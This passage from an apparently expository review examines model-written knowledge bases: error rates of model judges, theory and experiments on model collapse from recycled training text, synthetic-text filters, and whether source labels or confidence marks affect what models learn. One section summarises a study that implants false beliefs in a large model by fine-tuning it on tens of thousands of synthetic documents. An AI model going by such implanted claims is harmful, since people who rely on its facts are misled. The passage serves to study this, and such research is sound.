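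As with linting, a low contradiction rate means only that the pages agree. If a model resolves a contradiction by copying one page's date to the other, it removes a useful warning, so the contradiction should stay on record until somebody checks it against a source.

### When a model does the grading

Several of these results depend on a model's judgement of whether a source supports a claim. If the model makes mistakes, the reported rate can be badly off in either direction. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejects, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The audit will then report

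reported share = *u* · (1 − *b*) + (1 − *u*) · *a*

The 12.6% that Saxena and colleagues report for finance could come from very different situations:

| Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted | True unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 10% | About 3% |
| 2% | 40% | About 18% |

Checking more claims doesn't help, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them. People have to grade a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected claims to estimate *a* and *b*. The Wikipedia study did half of this by having people check the agent's 44 flags. They confirmed only 23, so the count would have been almost twice as high without their review. They could not review every unflagged fact as thoroughly, so the result is a minimum.

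A model judge can agree with human raters on average scores but disagree with them on single claims. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between their model judge and human raters, but they compared average scores for whole systems. That supports using the judge to rank systems, but it doesn't show that the judge is right about a given sentence, which is what a verification status records. In the document-editing study, general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from purpose-built software. A model judge may be good at detecting that a text has changed in general but often miss a specific change, such as 200 grams becoming 800.

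A model judge may also accept a claim because it learned the fact in training, even if the fact isn't in the supplied passage. Adam and Kliegr told their model to use only the passage, but a model may not follow that instruction. It is better to test the judge with true claims that the passage doesn't support and see whether it rejects them.

A knowledge base needs separate statuses for "checked by a model" and "checked by a person", and the first should link to the model's error rates on a human-graded sample. *L-MARS* goes further by publishing a model's provisional labels beside the final human ones, so readers can see which labels a person changed.

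## Theory and experiments on training with recycled text

Recycled text is model-written text that developers use to train a later model. Rewriting alone can damage a page, but training on recycled text also changes the model that writes the next pages. Most research on this loop measures lost variety, such as fewer rare words or less difference between answers. Far fewer experiments count false claims, which are the errors a verification record should help people catch.

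### A distribution estimated from its own samples

The simplest case needs no neural network. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 sentences about the Corvane Bridge, and one of them mentions the lost toll book. A program learns each sentence's exact share of the collection, here 0.1%, and draws 1,000 sentences at random, using those shares as probabilities. These replace the old ones, and the program repeats the process on them.

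On average, one new sentence mentions the toll book, but the chance that none does is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the program learns a share of zero and can never produce the sentence again. If the draw yields two or three copies, the sentence survives for now but may still disappear later. Because a lost sentence never returns, the collection narrows even though the program learns every share perfectly.

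| Copies among 1,000 sentences | Chance that all are gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If the rounds continue long enough, the whole collection will consist of copies of a single sentence. A sentence with a starting share of *q* has probability *q* of being the one that remains.

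The same process shrinks the variance when the data are measurements instead of sentences. The program fits a bell curve to some numbers, draws new numbers from the curve and fits again. Suppose chance makes the estimated variance 50% too large in one round and 50% too small in the next. The two errors average zero, but 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75, so the variance falls by a quarter. Over many rounds, repeatedly multiplying the variance by random factors that average 1 drives it towards zero. The estimated mean also drifts from the true value, because each round starts from the previous estimate and nothing corrects the error.

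Complete collapse takes a very long time in a large collection. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated its rate for several simple distributions and found that forgetting is slow when each round has many samples. But an item that occurs only once is no safer in a large collection than in a small one. A sentence that occurs once in a million still has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next million sampled. Many claims in a specialist wiki probably occur only once or twice, so they are at risk long before the collection as a whole looks narrower.

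### The experiment that made collapse famous

Model collapse became widely known through Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare items, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. For the bell curve, they proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. Real models have two sources of error besides sampling error. A model may be too simple for the data, as when someone fits one bell curve to numbers with two peaks, and the training procedure may miss the best fit.

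In their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model wrote a 64-token continuation for every passage, and these continuations became the next round's training text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor, though those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

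Most of the generated text became more typical of what the first model would write, which is a loss of variety, while a growing minority became text that the first model would almost never write. The second change is closer to invention, but the study did not count true and false sentences. Its sample output suggests that a count would have been useful. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the model trained on real articles already described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century", and the next model put a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

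### Replacing old data or adding to it

In this experiment, each round's text replaced most or all of the previous round's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original data and the text from every later round, and trained each new model on all of it. They found that models trained this way did not collapse.

The bell curve shows why keeping earlier data limits the loss of variance. If each round adds *n* numbers to the pile, the expected fraction of variance lost is 1/*n* at the first fit, then 1/(4*n*), 1/(9*n*) and so on, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. These losses have a finite total. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Kazdan and colleagues that the final variance is a fraction sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*) of the original. That is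 about 84% for batches of ten and 98% for batches of a hundred. If each batch replaces the earlier data instead, the variance eventually falls to zero.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compared several mixtures, using a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The text was Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and these are the results after 12 rounds:

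| Training text in each round | Rare words kept | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written only | 20% | 7.7 times the start |
| 10% human-written | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% human-written | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% human-written | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation like the one for the toll book, using only the word counts, predicted the share of rare words to within 3 percentage points in every round of the first four rows. So in this simple model, the loss of rare words comes from chance in sampling. Keeping all earlier text preserved every rare word, but the model still ended up worse at predicting human text than it was at the start.

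Researchers disagree about how much real data each round needs. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves, for the bell curve, that mixing in a gradually shrinking share of real data fails in the long run. The share of real data also shrinks when data accumulates across rounds, but the variance persists, probably because the accumulated data includes the early synthetic rounds, which are still close to the original.

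Accumulating text in a knowledge base preserves false claims along with true ones, a drawback these results don't measure. After ten rounds that each add as much text as the original set, the originals make up one eleventh of the total. The engineer's report, with its "probably," is in that eleventh, while the rest may say simply that the bridge opened in 1884. A model trained on all the text would then see the confident version more often. Keeping the originals helps most if the records also show which texts are originals.

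### The dispute over realistic conditions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight different definitions of collapse. They sort them into three families, but a different grouping makes it easier to see which definitions concern false claims:

| What counts as collapse | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises sharply | Overall fit |
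| Error on real data rises at all | Overall fit |
| Error on real data grows without limit | Overall fit |
| Extra training data helps less than it used to | Overall fit |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | Lost variety |
| Distinct groups in the data merge or vanish | Lost variety |
| Rare items vanish | Lost variety |
| Models produce things the real data would not contain | Invented content |

Only the last definition comes close to covering false claims, and it fits imperfectly, because a false sentence such as "The Corvane Bridge opened in 1874" would look normal among real sentences about bridges.

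Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the experiments on collapse as fragmented by different measures and tools. They are building a common test framework.

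Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results depend on conditions that leading developers do not create. Developers keep older text and add synthetic text to it, their datasets grow, and their filtering improves. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect rare data to disappear, though they can't say how much or how fast. Taking the simple sampling model at face value, they calculate that people could train trillions of models on today's stock of text before noticing the onset of total collapse.

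Not everyone accepts this view. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. Part of the disagreement is again about definitions, since a small amount of synthetic data may raise the error slightly, or make extra data less useful, without ruining the model. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, on which the argument relies heavily, but the objection to deleting all old data seems right for models trained on the web.

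The objection that it is unrealistic to assume the data is replaced each round is less convincing for wikis. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conditions to the pretraining of large models and accept that other settings may differ. An owner who fine-tunes a model on the current pages, lets that model rewrite them and then fine-tunes again on the result does replace the data each round. Karpathy's design makes this easy to avoid because it keeps the raw sources unchanged, but they help a later model only if the owner includes them in its training text.

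### Restarting a model or carrying its weights forward

Training on recycled text can carry over the model's weights from one round to the next, as well as the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, ran 50 rounds in which a model wrote continuations of 1,000 short technical passages and then trained on those continuations. They restarted every round from the same base model in one setting and continued from the previous round's weights in the other.

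To measure variety, they converted the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts into embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then tracked the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix built from these lists, which falls as the answers become more similar. It fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 with carried-over weights. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the typical variance in one direction fell by about a third with restarts and by about 98% with carried-over weights.

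A second, more cautious measure reversed the ranking, falling by 142 for restarts and only 2 for carried-over weights. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the measure's large allowance for answers outside the sample, which can hide an early loss of variety. Their explanation is plausible, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either figure as the amount of collapse. Both measure variety rather than truth, so a model that gave the same correct answer to every rephrasing of a question would score badly.

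### Facts measured separately from fluency

Two studies tested factual accuracy directly. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on short blocks of Wikipedia text. The previous round's model had generated 25%, 50% or 100% of the text. After each round, they tested the model on up to 500 exam questions from five subjects, including geography and world religions.

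The paper describes three stages. The model first gives mostly reliable answers, then wrong answers in the correct form, and finally incoherent text, when it scores about as well as guessing. With 100% synthetic text, the second stage began early and the third followed. With 25% or 50%, the second stage began later and the model did not reach the third during the experiment. In one example from the 50% run, the model assigned a probability of 98% to a wrong answer in round 11. But the original model had also got that question wrong, and one round of training had corrected it, so individual answers don't get steadily worse.

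Results also depended on the prompt format. In tests on American history, prompts that included worked examples failed by round 6, while prompts for a short answer stayed above guessing until about round 8. Some of the measured loss therefore reflects a weaker ability to follow a format. When the training text covered world religions, accuracy in that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 for general text. Over 14 rounds, that is a difference of about 11 answers in a hundred, though the result comes from one small model and one subject.

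The study shows that recycled text can erode knowledge a model already had. Because the exam questions had no particular connection with the training passages, the results don't show whether a model learns a specific false claim from a page.

Le's second experiment comes closer to that. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and wrote sentences such as "X lives in Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in the training text and others about once. In each round, OPT-125m trained on a mixture of new, correct sentences and sentences that the previous model had written. Between rounds, a fixed share of the people moved. Because the names were invented, the model could not know the answers from elsewhere. With 30% correct new text, the average results for rounds 6 to 10 were:

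| People who move each round | Restarted model: correct / outdated | Carried-over weights: correct / outdated | Correct new text only, restarted: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 55% |
| 10% | 18% / 3% | 50% / 8% | 53% |
| 40% | 12% / 8% | 28% / 21% | 53% |

Carrying the weights forward helped a lot when nobody moved, since each round added new facts to the old ones, but it led the model to give old addresses when people moved often. In a separate test on research abstracts, carried-over weights worsened the loss of rare words. A method that preserves facts can therefore reduce variety, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

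Le explains the results for restarted models with a short formula. Let *q* be the share of facts that a model has right, φ the chance that new text supplies a fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and *u* the chance that it changes in the world:

next *q* = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − *u*) · *q*

If new text supplies 10% of the facts and copying preserves 90%, *q* settles at 53% when no facts change and at 37% when 10% of them change in each round. Le estimated φ and σ from the runs in which nobody moved and then predicted the other runs without further adjustment. The average error was below 3 percentage points for people whom the text mentioned a few times or about once.

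Le's test cannot distinguish a model that had forgotten an address from one that had learned a wrong one, because it took the most probable of the 50 cities as the model's answer. Only the outdated answers are clearly false claims that survived by copying. They are relevant to wikis because a date beside each claim ("true as of March 2026") would let a developer remove old addresses before training. The name of the bridge's owner can go out of date in the same way, unlike the bridge's opening date.

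### Detecting and filtering machine-written text

To help keep recycled text out of training, *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections whose origin nobody recorded. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences tail off, and how much three small language models differ in which text they predict well. It then compares the results with those for human text from before generative AI became widespread. The further a collection is from that reference, the more machine-written text it probably contains.

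The score ranked test collections by their share of synthetic text, even when the text came from a model family that the developers had held out. But the developers' first method of setting a threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and they had to replace it. When they fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, so they could not test whether removing the synthetic text restores accuracy. They also warn that removing more than the true share of synthetic text can do harm. All of these experiments were small.

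A detector of this kind identifies machine-written text rather than factual errors. It would flag nearly all of an LLM wiki, including the correct pages, and pass a human-written page with a wrong date. The wiki's owner already knows that a model wrote the pages, and a simple label is more reliable than statistical detection, which is useful when text has lost its label.

Another kind of filter keeps only the synthetic text that looks best. Le generated twice as much text as needed and kept the half to which the current OPT-125m assigned the highest probability. After ten rounds, 5% of the rare words were left, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Filters that selected text resembling human writing did similar damage to the simple word model. A filter that favoured rare words kept more of them but also kept the errors around them. All these filters measure resemblance to existing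 text, and a rare true claim resembles it less than a common false one.

A filter can also fail because it compares text with too narrow a set of real data. Qiao and colleagues studied hospitals and banks that can't pool their data, so each can judge synthetic data only against its own records. They proved that if every round keeps the items closest to one local target, variety shrinks to zero even when all the data accumulate. When the data follow a bell curve, this selection removes the protection that accumulating data would otherwise give.

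Their main experiments used images. After ten rounds with a skewed local reference, two of the three local selection methods did worse than random choice on a standard set of small photographs, but all three did better on a set of faces. References that combined information from several institutions produced the best overall image quality in all three datasets. The study concerns the variety of images, not the truth of claims, but a source checker can also rely on a skewed reference. If its library holds only English books, it will fail to confirm true claims that rest on Welsh parish registers, and an owner who deletes unconfirmed claims will gradually remove those claims from the wiki.

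### Verification that brings in new information

A verifier that knows the right answers can do better than any of these filters. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyse linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The model estimates the weights from real data, then uses them to generate new answers with some random noise added. A perfect verifier accepts each answer within a set distance of the truth, and the model learns from the accepted answers.

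For example, suppose the bridge is 100 metres long but the model's estimate is 103. Without noise, every answer is 103, and a verifier that allows an error of 1 metre rejects them all. With noise that has a standard deviation of 5 metres, about 13% of the answers fall between 99 and 101. Their average is about 100.04, so the model's error drops from 3 metres to about 4 centimetres. Although the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, each decision gives information about the true length.

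Sheen and Zhou prove that repeated rounds of this kind shrink the original error geometrically if training updates the whole model and the verifier is strict enough relative to the noise. When training updates only some of the weights, the error in the fixed weights adds noise to every accepted answer. A very strict verifier accepts too few answers to average that noise out, so making the verifier stricter can eventually increase the final error.

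These results assume a verifier that knows the truth exactly, and they concern numbers that can be slightly wrong. A claim about who designed the bridge is either right or wrong, and rejecting it teaches the model nothing about the right name. The general point still applies to source checking, because a checker who opens the engineer's report brings in information that the model's own output does not contain.

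*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model can prevent collapse without outside information by filtering its output according to its own confidence. Le's similar likelihood filter made the loss of rare words much worse, but the two studies use different measures and the proof depends on its own assumptions. For false claims, the main worry is confidence in a wrong answer, as in the 98% example from Keisha and colleagues, because a filter based on the model's confidence would keep that answer.

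### Errors that a checker cannot see

None of these studies tracks a wiki's claims through repeated rounds of rewriting, training and checking, but a simple calculation shows how errors could accumulate. If each round turned 2% of the correct claims into wrong ones (an assumed rate) and nobody checked them, about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of the initially correct claims would still be correct after ten rounds.

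Now suppose that a checker finds half of all wrong claims in each round, whether old or new, and restores them from the source. If *e* is the share of wrong claims, *c* the share of correct claims that a round corrupts, and *d* the share of errors that the checker finds, then

next *e* = (1 − *d*) · (*e* + *c* · (1 − *e*))

With *c* at 2% and *d* at 50%, the share settles at 1.96%. The checker misses half of the errors in each round, but those errors are checked again in the next round, so only 3% go undetected five times in a row.

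This works only if the checker has a fresh chance of finding each remaining error in every round. Suppose a quarter of new errors are of a kind that the checker never finds. About 0.5% of the claims then become permanently wrong in each round. After ten rounds, 4.8% of all claims contain these permanent errors, and another 1.4% contain ordinary errors that the checker hasn't found yet.

| Checking in each round | Wrong after 10 rounds | Wrong after 50 rounds |
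|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 64% |
| Finds 50% of all errors | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Finds 90% of all errors | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Finds 50%, but never sees a quarter of new errors | 6.3% | 23% |
| Finds 90% of the rest, with the same blind spot | 5.0% | 22% |
| Two checkers that each find 50%, with the same blind spot | 5.3% | 22% |
| The same first checker, and a second that finds 50% of every kind | 1.0% | 1.0% |

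If a checker has a blind spot, raising its detection rate from 50% to 90% barely helps. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot helps little more, but adding a mediocre one that misses different errors cuts the share of errors to 1%. A checker that resembles the writer is therefore weak, because the two may share a faulty transcription, a wrong date learned in training, or a habit of treating "probably" as a matter of style.

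The invisible errors are also recorded as having passed a check, so a developer who trains only on checked claims will keep all of them. Checking a claim ten times with the same model adds little to checking it once. The size of the blind spot in this example is a guess, but a person could estimate it by comparing a sample of these claims with the original scan. The experiments described here don't measure how often two language models miss the same error.

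The calculation leaves out several things that could increase errors. A checker may change true claims into false ones, and a rewriting method like EntiGraph can spread one false relation over many sentences. Checking only part of the wiki also lets more errors through. If in each round people check a random tenth of the claims and spot 80% of the errors in them, they find 8% of all errors, and about 12% of the claims are wrong after ten rounds.

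Complete checking therefore has to be easy enough for people to do it. Le includes the effort of checking in a theoretical model in which people write the text that trains the next AI model. A right answer is worth 1 point, finding it independently takes away 0.3 points, and asking the AI model takes away none. If people can only ask or find out for themselves, more and more of them ask until the AI model is right just 70% of the time. Both choices are then worth 0.7 points, and people are on average no better off than before the AI model existed. If people can also check its answers for 0.05 points and look up the truth when an answer is wrong, the average rises to 0.93. Checking is worthwhile in this example if it takes away less than 0.21 points. Le has tested these results only in simulations, but they suggest a practical use for precise citations, since a link to one sentence in a saved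 source takes much less time to check than a link to a whole book.

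## Experiments on whether models use source and confidence marks

A checker's verdict on the bridge date can affect the next model in two ways. Software can use the verdict to decide what goes into the training file, or the verdict can stay beside the claim in the training text, where the model may or may not learn from it. If neither happens, the verdict still helps readers and auditors but does not affect training.

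A filter acts on the marks before training, so the model doesn't have to interpret them. If the owner's rule excludes unchecked claims, the sentence about the bridge never enters the training file. The filters against collapse described earlier selected text by its resemblance to other text, whereas this one relies on a recorded check. It needs a cut-off, though, and a strict one can remove more true claims than false ones. A developer can soften the rule by including checked claims several times and unchecked ones once.

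Learning from marks would avoid the cut-off. The developer would keep every claim, and the model would give the doubtful ones less weight. Whether training works like this is a question for experiments, and the answer may depend on where the mark is:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Document label | A line above the page: "Company wiki, written by a model, unchecked" |
| Mark on a single claim | A tag or symbol beside one sentence: "UNCERTAIN: The Corvane Bridge opened in autumn 1884." |
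| Wording inside the claim | "The Corvane Bridge probably opened in autumn 1884." |

### Tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model can learn from experience which tag goes with reliable statements. They used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced many of the names with random aliases. Some training examples were definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions about an alias, such as what xyz did, with their answers.

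In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on definitions of aliases, each marked with one of two tags. The data also included questions about the aliases, and the answers always fitted the person named in the definition if it had one tag and never if it had the other. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but without any questions about them.

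The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions, each with new random strings. Because the tags had no meaning of their own, the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

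Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less reliable tags, which were right for 95% of the people. The model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true definitions with the bad one, even though the questions in its training data contradicted the tags in those cases. If a "verified" mark in a wiki worked the same way, a model would absorb the few wrong claims that carried it more readily than correct claims nobody had checked.

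Other details suggest the effect is fragile. It disappeared when the alias came after the name, and it weakened with larger training batches, though the model's overall performance also fell. In one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. The researchers used only toy data.

Each definition was a separate training document, so the tag marked both a document and a single claim. A footnote reports a small test of wording inside the claim, which used "is" and "is not" instead of the random tags and had no first stage. Direct questions about who an alias was showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about facts such as the person's country did not. This is very little evidence about a word like "probably", which weakens a claim without denying it.

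*Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models use source labels on documents. Each description of a chatbot in the fine-tuning data was labeled with one of two invented news outlets, and other examples in the data agreed with one outlet more often than the other. In every condition, the fine-tuned models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answers.

A model can use a tag in training without keeping a record of it. With the usual word order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. Developers who want a model to name its sources have to train it to do so. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) reports some success from inserting identifiers into the training documents and then training the model to cite them, but only when the researchers also augmented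 the data.

### Web addresses in front of documents

Ordinary web text comes with a document label that costs nothing, its address. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives a simple account of what such a label does. A model without one has to guess the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, source) · P(source | text)

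Suppose 1884 follows "the bridge opened in" 90% of the time in local histories and 40% of the time on a web forum. If the preceding text is equally likely to come from either source, the model should give 1884 a probability of 65%. If a label identifies the source, the model should give 90% for a local history or 40% for the forum, whether or not 1884 is the correct date.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model was trained to predict only the text after the name. The last 10% of the documents had no site name, so that the model would also work without one. A model that saw site names throughout training did much worse when tested without them, averaging 50.3 instead of 56.7.

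They trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and found gains at every size. These are the main results for 1.6 billion parameters, with average scores out of 100 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Training text | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, more of it | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Filtered by a quality classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 |
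| With site names | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| With a random string for each site | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| With topics written by a model | 160 billion | 56.6 |

Training with site names therefore gave the same average score as training on 50% more text. In the table's direct comparison, labelling scored 0.7 points higher than filtering. But the same classifier had already filtered the ordinary text once, so a second pass had little left to remove. Gao and colleagues say they don't claim that labels work better than data selection in general. They also ran each experiment only once.

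The random strings worked just as well as real names, even though they show only which documents come from the same place and contain no information about a site's reputation. A model evidently learns more efficiently when its training text shows which pages belong together. This would presumably help in the same way with a site full of mistakes.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Site names raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but filtering or adding ordinary text raised it to 37.8. With at most 1,000 questions and a single run per model, the remaining 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

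Labels had a clearer effect when the researchers added them before the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. A developer might be able to use a "human-checked" label in the same way, but the model would first need many examples in which that label went with better text.

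Two follow-up studies tested which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared full web addresses, topic labels and quality scores from 0 to 5. With addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Topic labels and quality scores had no clear benefit, and combining addresses with scores did worse than using no label.

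Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with finer labels. The original scores had only three possible values, because they had been rounded to whole numbers and the dataset's makers had discarded every page below 3. Raw scores multiplied by ten before rounding worked about as well as an address and also matched ordinary training with 60 billion tokens. Combining the score with the address again added nothing by the end of training.

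| Label in front of each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, whole numbers | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |

Matching 100 billion tokens with 60 billion corresponds to only about one point on these tests. The gain from addresses in the May study appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the average was 46.9 against 46.7. Gao and colleagues' training schedule brought no improvement in this set-up, perhaps because the data and tests were different.

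The quality scores don't measure truth either. They come from a classifier that imitates a language model's ratings of how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised page with the wrong opening date would score highly. An address can help simply because its last part often summarises the page. As Fan and colleagues point out in the later study, a model given the address can predict some of the words that follow by copying from it.

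The model learned nothing measurable from a label with three values, so a wiki's page grades of "high", "medium" or "low" may be too coarse to help in training, even if they help human editors.

Document labels have already been used beyond small experiments, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before every training text, mainly to make learning more efficient. In *MAPLE* (2026), an experiment on news, including such labels during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying them with the question. The benefit arises when several answers are valid and the label shows which one applies, as when the right answer depends on the country. Publication dates might help in the same way with facts that change over time, such as who is president, addresses or the ownership of a bridge.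 Plain mistakes are a different problem because they are not correct for any place or date.

### Documents labelled as false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of a warning label. The paper studies how firmly a model adopts false claims from its training text. For each of 24 claims, a model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

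Some of the claims were plausible, for instance that a golfer had turned down an offer in 2022, or that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Others were absurd, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube instead of an inverse square. The model ordinarily came to repeat most of these claims and use them in related tasks. It usually kept doing so when told that its training had included something false.

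In one variation, every document began with a line saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which statements were wrong. Both warnings reduced the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. When asked directly, the model identified the warnings and described the documents as false, so it could evidently read the warnings but didn't use them while learning.

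The apparent standing of the sources made no difference either. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removed them altogether, and the model adopted the claims just as well. Replacing technical language with everyday words somewhat weakened the model's adoption of the claims on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

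This result counts against document labels, because most errors in a wiki are plausible. An error such as "The Corvane Bridge opened in 1874" is much more like the golfer story than the gravity story. An "unchecked" label above a page is also a weaker warning than a statement that the page is false.

The models in this experiment had different evidence to learn from than those in the tag experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their models thousands of examples in which information with the good tag was right and information with the bad tag was wrong. The documents Slocum and colleagues used did not reward the model for heeding the warning. A "disputed" label may therefore work only if other text in the training data contradicts claims with that label more often than claims without it. Nobody has shown that this would be enough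 in a model of that size, and 40,000 documents about one claim are far more than most wikis contain.

One change that did work was turning the documents into conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false claims were true. After training, the model no longer stated the claims as facts when that instruction was absent. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it had learned them as part of a role. A wiki could hardly present its doubtful pages as pretence, but the experiment shows that a claim's context can affect what a model learns if it changes the model's task.

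### Confidence marks in SYNTH

SYNTH, a corpus that Pleias made from Wikipedia, is a much larger experiment with marks on single claims. According to *It's All Training* (2026), the company turned 58,698 articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, and trained models on nothing else. Two smaller fine-tuned language models wrote most of the corpus.

The first tool takes a passage and writes a question about it, following randomly chosen requirements such as difficulty, style and language. For 20% of the questions, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. If every question in the corpus had a confident answer, a model would learn to always answer confidently.

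The second tool receives the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. It writes a reasoning trace, which records the steps towards an answer, and then the answer. The traces use shorthand, with arrows for logical steps, boxes for checks, and circles that range from filled for "certain" to empty for "uncertain". Each symbol takes only one or two tokens, so even a small model can use many of them.

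In a trace about the Corvane Bridge, the decade might get a filled circle and the exact season an empty one, because the toll book is lost. Like TEI's degrees of certainty, the circles grade particular statements. But the tool that writes them learned from the traces of a stronger model, so a filled circle means a model treated the step as certain. It doesn't record that anyone compared the statement with the passage, so it is not a verification status.

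To see whether the trained models used the circles sensibly, the researchers asked each one what it knew about 500 subjects from the corpus. Another language model split the answers into separate claims and checked them against the Wikipedia articles. The researchers classified each trace as confident or uncertain by which kind of circle was more common in it, and left out ties.

| Model | Score after confident traces | Score after uncertain traces |
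|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In models with about 350 million parameters or more, the marks predicted how accurate an answer would be. The three larger models also gave 15–20% fewer facts after uncertain traces. The smallest model reduced its output too, from 11.7 facts to 10.6, but its facts were no more accurate after confident traces than after uncertain ones. The researchers conclude that models learn to say less when uncertain at a smaller size than they need for their confidence to match their accuracy.

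The marks are only weakly informative. Even in the best model, only half of the facts after a confident trace were supported. The paper reports that the larger models separate confident from uncertain traces most cleanly, but the gap is widest for the 350-million model and narrowest for the 600-million one. The scoring also appears to penalize facts that the article neither supports nor contradicts, so some of the drop after uncertain traces may come from vague statements rather than false ones.

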